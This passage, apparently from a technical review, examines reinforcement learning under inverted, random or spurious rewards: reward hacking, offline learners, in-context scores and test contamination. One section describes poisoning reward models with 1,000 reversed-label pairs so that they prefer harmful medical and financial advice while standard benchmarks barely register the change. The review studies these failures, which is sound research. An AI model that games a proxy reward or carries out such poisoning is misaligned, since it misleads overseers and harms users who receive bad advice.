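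The way rubrics work makes this plausible. If a medical rubric requires an answer to name the correct dose and mention side effects, removing one criterion from the rubric still leaves a reward for meeting the other. Negating both criteria rewards any answer that meets neither, including an empty one. The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the policy wrote empty answers or elaborate wrong ones.

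### Rewards that are inverted for only some responses

A reward model may rank most responses correctly and still reverse the sign of the advantage for a few. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these reversals are a frequent cause of *reward hacking*, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls.

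They illustrate the idea with a policy that chooses among eight actions, each described by six numerical features. The reward model and the true reward both give each of the first three features a weight of 1. For each of the other three, the reward model's weight is 0.4 and the true weight is −0.1.

Actions 1 to 3 are good and actions 4 to 6 are bad, and the reward model scores all six correctly because they involve only the first three features. Actions 7 and 8 involve only the disputed features. If an action's values on these features add up to 10, the reward model scores it 4, but its true reward is −1. Actions 7 and 8 have the highest advantages under the reward model, although their true advantages are negative.

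The policy starts with equal probabilities for all eight actions and trains with Dr. GRPO. It converges on actions 7 and 8, and the true reward collapses. The reward model has the correct sign for the other six actions, but it ranks these two highest. As they become more common, the policy's average score rises until it exceeds the scores of the good actions. The good actions then have negative advantages, so training suppresses them. An inversion that initially affects two actions can therefore spread to others without any change in the reward model.

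#### Giving less weight to fragile signs

Ono and colleagues developed a method called SignCert-PO that tries to identify unreliable signs during training. In its last step, a typical reward model multiplies a list of features by a list of weights and adds the results. The method calculates how far those weights would have to move to reverse the sign of a response's advantage:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

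Here $A_j$ is the advantage of response $j$, $h_j$ is its list of features, and $\bar h$ is the average list for the group. The denominator is the distance between the two lists. A small $\Delta_j$ means a slightly different reward model could have given the advantage the opposite sign.

The method then multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is an adjustable threshold. Suppose one response has an advantage of 2 and a distance of 10 from the group average, so $\Delta_j=0.2$. Another has an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 1, so $\Delta_j=0.5$. With $\epsilon=0.25$, their advantages become −0.5 and +0.25. The method reverses the larger advantage because its sign was more fragile.

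In each batch, the method chooses $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the settings tested, falls below the threshold. It therefore always reverses some advantages, even when the reward model is accurate. In the eight-action example, actions 7 and 8 have small values of $\Delta_j$ because they are far from the average on features that the reward model gives little weight, and reducing their influence prevents the collapse.

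#### Results with language models

To test the method on language models, Ono and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model to represent the true reward. They trained a weaker reward model on the gold model's preferences, then used the weaker model to train the policy. The gold model then compared the policy's responses with reference responses, which gave the win rates below. TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarize, and AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

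| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both policies worse than they were at the start, while SignCert-PO improved them. The largest gain was with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, and it held when a different language model compared the same policies' summaries, with Dr. GRPO winning 13.3% of the time and SignCert-PO 43.7%. On the other TL;DR tasks, the difference was small or the results varied widely between runs.

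The share of wrong signs grew during ordinary training and stayed lower with SignCert-PO. This fits the explanation but does not show that wrong signs came first, because a policy that drifts towards unfamiliar responses for another reason also makes the reward model less accurate. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses worked nearly as well as changing the advantages. With this retraining, Dr. GRPO reached 57.6% in a single run with Pythia 1B.

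SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and true reward collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the gold model's evaluations on the test prompts, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do. More fundamentally, $\Delta_j$ measures whether a sign is stable, not whether it is correct. If a reward model has firmly learned the wrong preference, its wrong signs can look reliable.

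### Inverting a reward model with 1,000 examples

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately taught two published reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to prefer harmful advice. They further trained each model on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for medical or financial advice. Each pair had one sound response and one plausible but harmful response, and the labels marked the harmful one as better.

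The researchers then tested the models on new pairs from eight areas of advice. A different language model had written these pairs, so the reward models could not succeed just by recognizing the first language model's style. Before the extra training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful response. After training on medical advice alone, it preferred the harmful response in 86.0% of pairs from the seven non-medical areas. After training on financial advice alone, it did so in 97.3% of pairs from the seven non-financial areas.

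The inversion spread unevenly across topics. The model trained on medical advice preferred harmful advice in every pair about home safety, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to any one area, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medical model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs and the financial model in 36.9%. The models had thus learned more than a preference for bad medical or financial advice, but had not reversed every judgment about harm.

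As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy of the Llama-based model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical responses, with the more polite response in each pair marked as better. This copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. Narrow training therefore weakened the original preference slightly even without harmful examples, but the preference inverted only when the labels were reversed.

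Both kinds of training also made the model's scores for sound and harmful responses much more similar. The original model scored sound advice about 37 points higher than harmful advice on average, and the polite version scored it about 3 points higher. The two inverted versions scored harmful advice about 3 to 4 points higher. The model's internal features for sound and harmful responses also became more alike. In the inverted versions, the features of harmful responses pointed more closely in the direction that earns a high score.

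An inverted reward model with a small difference in scores can be as dangerous as one with a large difference, because GRPO rescales the scores in each group. A consistent preference of 3 points can produce advantages as large as a preference of 37 points.

A standard test of reward models would barely have revealed the problem. On RewardBench 2, which covers subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training. Both scores were higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. Even the safety score fell only from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3, respectively.

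Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same examples. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the full pairs raised its preference for harmful responses from 24.8% to between 66.8% and 71.2%, less than in the reward model. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers measured the language model's preference by which response it assigned a higher probability, and that probability, unlike a single score for the response, also depends on wording.

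## Why a negated reward can leave offline and in-context learners unharmed

An *online* learner, such as the Connect Four player in the last section, acts, receives a reward and acts again, so under a reversed reward it can search for failures and practise them. An *offline* learner takes no actions during training and has to work out a better policy from a fixed record of what other policies did. This is useful in fields such as robotics and healthcare, where trial and error can do serious damage.

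Each entry in the record contains a state, an action, the reward and the state that followed. The main difficulty is that the learner can only guess the value of actions missing from the record. Because it chooses actions with high estimates, it tends to pick the ones it has overestimated. Most modern offline algorithms therefore use *pessimism*, which means assigning a low value to actions that are rare or absent in the record. Some subtract a penalty that grows as an action becomes rarer, some exclude rare actions, and some keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour.

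### Training on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic learners can do well even with a negated reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are popular in practice; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target total reward.

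Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection in which simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah") learn to run. Li and colleagues trained on each dataset with four kinds of reward: the true rewards, zero for every step, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards negated.

The hopper's true reward is 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. Under the negated reward, the hopper loses a point for every upright step, so an online learner would do best by falling over immediately.

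The table shows ATAC's scores under the true reward, scaled so that 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "expert" data from a well-trained one, and "medium-expert" data from both. "Medium-replay" data come from the many policies a learner passed through during training. "Copying" is a policy that imitates the recorded actions without using rewards.

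| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Copying | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
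| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the hopper's medium dataset, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true reward and much higher scores than copying. With the negated reward, the hopper stayed upright for 998 steps on average, compared with 808 with the true reward and 457 in the dataset.

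The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, where a robot arm performs tasks such as opening a door. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC succeeded 73% of the time with true rewards, 72% with zero rewards, 73% with random ones and 71% with negated ones. Copying also succeeded 71% of the time, so on average even the true reward added little.

All of these agents were offline learners. Li and colleagues argue, without testing it experimentally, that an online learner's reward must correctly rank all the behaviour it might discover by exploring, while an offline learner's reward only has to correctly rank the policies that stay within the recorded data.

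### Avoiding a pit without any reward

A small example shows how pessimism can replace a reward. A robot starts on square 1 of a corridor, with a pit to its left and squares 2 and 3 to its right. Each episode lasts four steps, and every reward is zero. The dataset contains 100 episodes, and the recording of an episode stops if the robot falls into the pit.

| Number of runs | Moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
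| 60 | left | falls at step 1 |
| 30 | right, left, left | falls at step 3 |
| 10 | right, right, right, right | stands against the wall on square 3 at the end |

The learner assigns a value of −10 to any situation where the record stops before the fourth step, and to any action that the record does not contain. It treats the same square at different steps as different situations, and it calculates backwards from the end:

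- On square 3, moving right leads to the end of the episode, so it is worth 0.
- On square 2 at step 2, moving right leads to square 3 and is worth 0. Moving left leads back to square 1, where the only recorded move at step 3 ends in the pit, so it is worth −10.
- On square 1 at step 1, moving left leads into the pit and is worth −10. Moving right leads to square 2 and is worth 0.

The robot therefore walks right and never falls, even though 90 of the 100 recorded runs ended in the pit and the rewards contain no information about the pit. A policy that copies the most common action goes left and falls in immediately.

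Now suppose the true reward is 1 for every step that ends outside the pit, and the robot receives the negated reward. Walking right then gives a total reward of −4, but the pessimistic value of falling is still −10, so the robot still walks right. If the pessimistic value were −2, it would choose the pit.

The robot would also choose the pit if recording had continued while it lay there, because the pit would then be part of the record and lying in it would carry no penalty. The robot avoids the pit only because the runs that ended there are shorter than the others. Li and colleagues call this pattern a *length bias* and the tendency to stay within the record a *survival instinct*.

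A similar test used a grid with a key worth 1 point and lava worth −1. A simple pessimistic algorithm earned 0.92, the highest possible average, with each of the four kinds of reward. Copying earned −1.19.

For the hopper and walker experiments, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each fall from the datasets before training with wrong rewards, because a recorded fall would otherwise count as a safe place to stay. They tested the true reward with and without these steps, but the wrong rewards only without them. The hopper's success under a negated reward is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with the original data.

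Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC, whose score with true rewards on the hopper's medium data rose from 84.8 to 88.1, but it badly hurt CQL. On the walker's medium data, CQL's score with true rewards dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 after the deletion. CQL scored 14.5 with negated rewards, and most of that loss probably came from the deletion too.

Li and colleagues also used the true score to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and kind of reward. A developer with only the wrong reward could not do this, and might choose a setting as weak as the −2 in the corridor.

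### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}\le 0$$

Here $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the total training reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, with later rewards discounted. The cost $c_\mu$ is 1 whenever the policy takes an action that the record does not contain in that state, and 0 otherwise. The learner maximizes the training reward, whether or not that reward is correct, but only among policies that stay within the record for the whole task. This constraint follows from the low values outside the record, so nobody has to program it.

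Their main theorem says when the resulting policy is also good by the true reward. Apart from some technical assumptions, it has three conditions:

- The record covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. It must do nearly as well as any policy the record covers, even if the rewards outside the record are extremely low.
- The record has a *positive bias*. Any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, must earn at most $\epsilon$ less true reward than the best policy.

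The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most about $\epsilon$, plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. It also has only a small chance of going outside the recorded data.

The third condition assumes much of the conclusion, since it requires nearly every policy the learner might settle on to be good. The proof adds that ordinary pessimistic algorithms find such policies without being designed to. An offline learner can therefore succeed if either its reward is right or its data are positively biased.

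Positive bias can arise when the best policy produced all the data, because a learner can then stay within the data only by imitating that policy. This explains why the reward made no difference on the hopper's expert data. Positive bias can also take the form of length bias, which arises when people stop a robot before it does damage, or when a run ends because the robot has fallen. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues created length bias by marking success as a permanent end state and cutting off failed runs after 500 steps. They note that the original version, where every run lasts 500 steps, generally has no length bias.

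The theorem also predicts that a policy will stay safe if the record contains only safe states. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every step that caused harm and then training with the true reward. ATAC stayed within the permitted amount of harm on 9 tasks, while the best specialized method for each task, trained on the full record, did so on 7.

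The bias can also work against the designer, because a pessimistic learner may stay close to the recorded behaviour even when most of it is bad and the reward is correct. Li and colleagues warn that social prejudices in the recorded behaviour would be hard to remove by changing the rewards.

### Datasets on which the reward matters

In the half-cheetah datasets, every run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so good and bad runs are equally long. On the medium-expert data, where recorded runs score from about 0 to nearly 100, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 with the negated one. The negated-reward score was lower than both the average recorded run and the score from copying the recorded behaviour. Pessimism kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but the negated reward favoured the worse behaviour in that data.

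Negating the reward cut ATAC's score by about half on the medium-replay datasets for the hopper and walker, though ATAC still scored well above copying. These datasets contain many ways to stay upright, some much slower than others, and the learner needs a reward to choose among them. More varied data can therefore make a learner more dependent on its reward, even though researchers usually recommend such data because it allows a better policy.

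These results raise doubts about offline benchmarks. If an algorithm scores well on a dataset where zero rewards work equally well, its score does not show that it can use a reward. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts their three wrong rewards and treats a dataset as unsuitable for testing reward learning if training with them leads to high performance.

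Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for how hard it is in practice to find a policy that stays within the recorded data. Their experiments did not cover learners that work from camera images or that build an explicit model of their surroundings.

### Rewards in a language model's context

A language model can also improve from a record without any change to its weights. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a developer puts the model's earlier attempts at a task and their scores into the prompt, then asks the model to try again. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores contribute to the improvement.

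Qwen-3.5-9B attempted 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming benchmarks, scored by the share of tests passed, and ScienceWorld is a text game about school science. The model made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each science task. The prompt showed earlier attempts with true scores, flipped scores (the best attempt received the worst score and vice versa), random scores or no scores. For comparison, the model also made attempts without seeing any earlier ones.

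On all three benchmarks, the model did better with its earlier attempts and their true scores than without them. Flipping the scores preserved most of this gain, though results on the programming tasks were slightly lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's performance was 0.028 higher on MBPP+ and 0.005 higher on HumanEval+ with true scores than with random ones. Both differences could be due to chance, although the confidence intervals would allow an advantage of up to about 0.1.

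In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues kept the same five attempts in the prompt and changed only their scores. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, for 360 model-task combinations in total. In 213 of these, earlier attempts with true scores did not help. In 133, they helped, but flipped or random scores worked at least as well. True scores were better than both in only 14. This count may understate the value of true scores, because ties count against them and are likely when a task has few tests. In the first experiment, where attempts accumulated, about half of the improvement on MBPP+ was on tasks where true scores did best.

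#### Repeating earlier attempts

To find out what the model was using, Kwon and colleagues measured how often it reproduced a program from the prompt. When the prompt contained no earlier attempts, 16.3% of the model's programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. Adding those ten to the prompt without scores raised the share to 34.3%. The share was still about 27% when every score was set to zero, and about 30% when the model was told to try something different.

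The scores had a small effect in the expected direction. The model repeated the best attempt in 3.0% of cases when it had its true score and in 1.6% when it had the worst possible score. But moving the same attempt to the end of the list raised the rate to over 13%.

The attempts did not have to be correct, or even coherent. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with real attempts in the prompt, 0.243 with their lines shuffled, and 0.251 with lines from different programs mixed together. Attempts at a different task lowered it to 0.122. But in ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as the model's own accumulated attempts, so the evidence that attempts must be relevant comes mainly from programming.

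#### What the offline and in-context results have in common

In both cases, most of the useful information was in the recorded behaviour, and changing the reward left that behaviour in place. The hopper's record showed which actions allowed a run to continue. The language model's earlier attempts gave it material to imitate, such as the general form of a solution. The mechanisms differ, since the offline learner plans ahead to avoid leaving the record, while the language model tends to repeat what it has just read. (The next section covers random rewards that change a language model's weights.)

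In both cases, the reward matters when something uses it to choose between good and bad behaviour in the record, as happened with the half-cheetah's mixed data. When Kwon and colleagues used the true scores to choose attempts for the prompt, the highest-scoring attempts led to better results than the lowest-scoring ones. Wording also mattered. When they replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with labels from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels did reduce performance.

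Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, such as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. This model learns from many tasks to predict the best action from a list of earlier actions and their rewards. If the task is to find the best of several slot machines, the model can identify it only from the rewards, so false rewards can mislead it. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained the model against simulated attackers who altered some of the rewards in its context. They report that it then outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed to withstand corrupted rewards.

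## Random and wrong rewards that raised language models' test scores

Test scores can also rise substantially when a model's weights are trained on random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when a coin toss decided each reward, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers were rewarded.

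### The rewards and the models

Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per question and no KL penalty. The model scored 49.4% before training, and the runs differed only in how they assigned rewards.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | its answer is the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
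| Incorrect | its answer matches that most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin toss succeeds | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues call a reward *spurious* if it has little, no or even a negative correlation with correctness, which covers the random and incorrect rewards. (The next section returns to majority votes.)

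The probability of a random reward affected the speed of learning but not the final result. Rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of answers raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one group in 63 contains a rewarded answer, and the other groups have no effect on the policy.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with all the non-random rewards. For Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random and incorrect rewards rarely helped and sometimes lowered scores, although correct rewards improved several of these models.

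The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended, the rewards that were unrelated to correctness or only approximated it changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

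### Why the result is puzzling

A coin toss rewards correct and wrong answers equally often, so $J$ is zero. Every answer in a GRPO group has the same chance of a high or low advantage, and the group's advantages add up to zero, so the average update is zero too.

When most of the model's answers are correct, random rewards go mostly to correct answers, but most of the unrewarded answers are correct too. Training makes the unrewarded answers less likely by the same amount as it makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the model's accuracy does not explain why random rewards help.

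In the experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues, the policy barely improved or training collapsed when $J$ was zero. A gain of 21.4 points is hard to reconcile with either result unless something other than the reward improved the policy.

### Writing code without running it

Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run this code, so it wrote the supposed output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues suggest that this training made the model more likely to use a useful method it had already learned.

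They tested this by forcing the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. They also changed the format reward so that answers with code earned nothing, and the gain disappeared.

After the same change, the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score by as much, so writing code cannot be the only habit involved. If the model's accuracy had stayed the same both on answers with code and on answers without it, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points. The untrained model also tended to repeat itself, and a reward for avoiding repetition raised its score too.

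The Llama models that Shao and colleagues examined did not write code in their answers. A version of OLMo2-7B trained on example responses wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Making code more common would not help such a model.

Shao and colleagues offer two further explanations for the gains from the incorrect reward. Many of the wrong answers are close to the correct ones, so rewarding them reinforces mostly sound reasoning. The checker also has to find an answer before comparing it, so the reward encourages the right format. Zhu and Kang later found that wrong reference answers worked no better than a format reward, which supports the second explanation.

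A low starting score may account for part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless placeholder Latin in the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only 2 points less than after training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize the baselines in several papers, including Shao and colleagues'. They argue that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a good standard prompt.

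### Clipping

Shao and colleagues argue that the gains came from GRPO's clipping. GRPO collects a batch of answers and then makes several updates from it, eight in these experiments. At each update, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the batch. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage has none once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

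Under a coin-toss reward, positive and negative advantages are equally common and cancel out on average, unless clipping removes one of them. The average push on the probability is therefore proportional to

$$\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if }\rho<0.8\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if }0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\ -1 & \text{if }\rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model can give only two answers, each a single token, and chooses A 85% of the time and B 15% of the time. The lower and upper limits are 68% and 102% for A, and 12% and 18% for B. A can't reach its upper limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. The table shows what happens if chance updates change B's probability.

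| Probability of B | Ratio for B | Rewarded samples of B | Unrewarded samples of B | Average push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 | no effect | push B down | down |
| 15% | 1.00 | push B up | push B down | none |
| 10% | 0.67 | push B up | no effect | up |

Shao and colleagues emphasize the first row. Clipping limits how much a rare token's probability can rise, while a common token such as A never reaches its upper limit. They conclude that clipping shifts probability towards what the model already tends to produce, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

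In the last row, however, B has become too rare, so clipping makes B more likely and A less likely. With only two answers, clipping therefore pulls the policy back towards its earlier state whichever way it has moved, and does not favour A. A steady shift towards A would need another cause, such as an interaction between many tokens or between successive batches.

#### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They either switched it off in the code or changed one of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1, so clipping never takes effect. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose, code became more common and the score increased by about 21 points. Without clipping, the average score did not reliably improve.

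The comparison has two weaknesses. Changing the batch sizes also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight. When the researchers switched clipping off in the code, the results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high scores. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism open. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they present clipping more firmly as the explanation and state that such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability.

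Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (a different group from the one that developed the distributional reward critic), repeated the experiment with the same main settings and found nearly the reverse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than their experiment because it compares sizes instead of averages. The unclipped update points in random directions and averages zero, so a much smaller correction could still matter if it always pointed the same way.

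Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. In their own experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5's training data included the test. Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, which can include published test questions and their solutions. This is known as *contamination*. On this view, random rewards made the model better at recalling answers it had memorized.

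To test for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each question. A model that was not trained on the question should rarely complete it word for word.

| Model and test | Completed the question exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
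| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench questions came from a version released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. Similarly, on AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 questions exactly but none of the 2025 ones, and the gains from random rewards followed the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that the model had memorized many MATH-500 questions, but it does not show that random rewards raise scores by making the model recall the answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in questions from common tests. Memorized answers could not explain this. However, the model stopped writing code when they rewrote the questions as different stories, so its method may depend on familiar wording.

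Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template, a standard wrapper around the question, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Training with spurious rewards mostly brought the score back to its level without the template. The gains were marginal on a version of the model already trained to follow instructions.

#### New arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Their *RandomCalculation* set consists of random expressions built from whole numbers from 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, using expressions with 5 steps in one experiment and 10 in another.

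The answers often have many decimal places, so the model almost never gets them exactly right. The correct reward therefore depends on how close the model's answer $a$ is to the true value $b$:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75. An answer of 8,600 earns just under 0.5, and an answer of 0 earns almost nothing.

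With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding the model's most common wrong answers did little better. Both sometimes gave small gains on 5-step problems, probably because the model learned the answer format, but these gains faded on 10-step problems.

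Inverting the reward, so that $r$ became $1-r$, made performance collapse rapidly. As with other inverted rewards, failing was easy, because an answer of 0 earns almost the full inverted reward on nearly every problem. Rewarding a particular wrong answer is less destructive because the policy still has to produce a plausible result for each problem.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But besides avoiding contamination, their experiment used a different kind of problem, a much smaller training set and a graded reward. Long calculations also leave less room to improve through better formatting or choice of method, so random rewards might have failed on them even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500.

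Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training with random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They interpret the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of memorized solutions. The overlap would also be high if the model knew a standard method for a familiar kind of question and kept using it.

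### Model strength and entropy

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's strength and its entropy. A policy's *entropy* is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates its probability on a few. Some researchers have reported that lowering entropy improves reasoning even without external reward, so clipping might help by lowering it.

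In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. For a choice between two answers, their theory predicts that random rewards without clipping lower entropy on average if the more likely answer has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. The 85% policy in the earlier example would therefore tend to become less decisive without clipping.

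But accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in some where entropy fell, and it stagnated in another run where entropy fell. Concentrating probability on one response helps only if that response is good, and on hard problems it may be a common mistake.

Stronger models seemed to benefit more. Without clipping, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. When the researchers trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, this model and the larger QwQ-32B improved, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without clear progress.

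#### How much signal random rewards lose

To explain the role of strength, Chen and colleagues calculated how much reinforcement correct answers lose under random rewards. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With a perfect verifier, their rewards minus the group average add up to

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)$$

If 12 of 16 answers are correct, this total is 3. Chen and colleagues call the difference between this total and the total under random rewards the *damage*. For $n$ correct answers out of $G$, the average damage is $n(G-n)/G$, and the variance is a quarter of that. With 14 correct answers instead of 12, the average damage falls from 3 to 1.75, and the variance falls in proportion. The lower variance could explain why strong models' scores fluctuated less.

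This does not explain why those scores rise. The average damage equals the whole signal from a perfect verifier, so random rewards provide no net reinforcement of correct answers, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 suffers the same average damage as one with 14, although Chen and colleagues expect only the stronger model to benefit. They add that a stronger model suffers relatively less damage from rewarded wrong answers and more from unrewarded correct ones, but this changes only the composition of the damage.

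Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination cannot explain the gains, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved while the smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. But they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the model that R1-Distill-Llama-8B was built from and the model that taught it. The comparison suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain, but it does not show whether a gain on MATH-500 requires contamination.

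### Looking for memorization inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. The team first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more probable, while the full text of questions and answers became less probable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less probable. Yan and colleagues argue that training damaged Qwen's general model of language while strengthening a direct route from familiar questions to stored answers.

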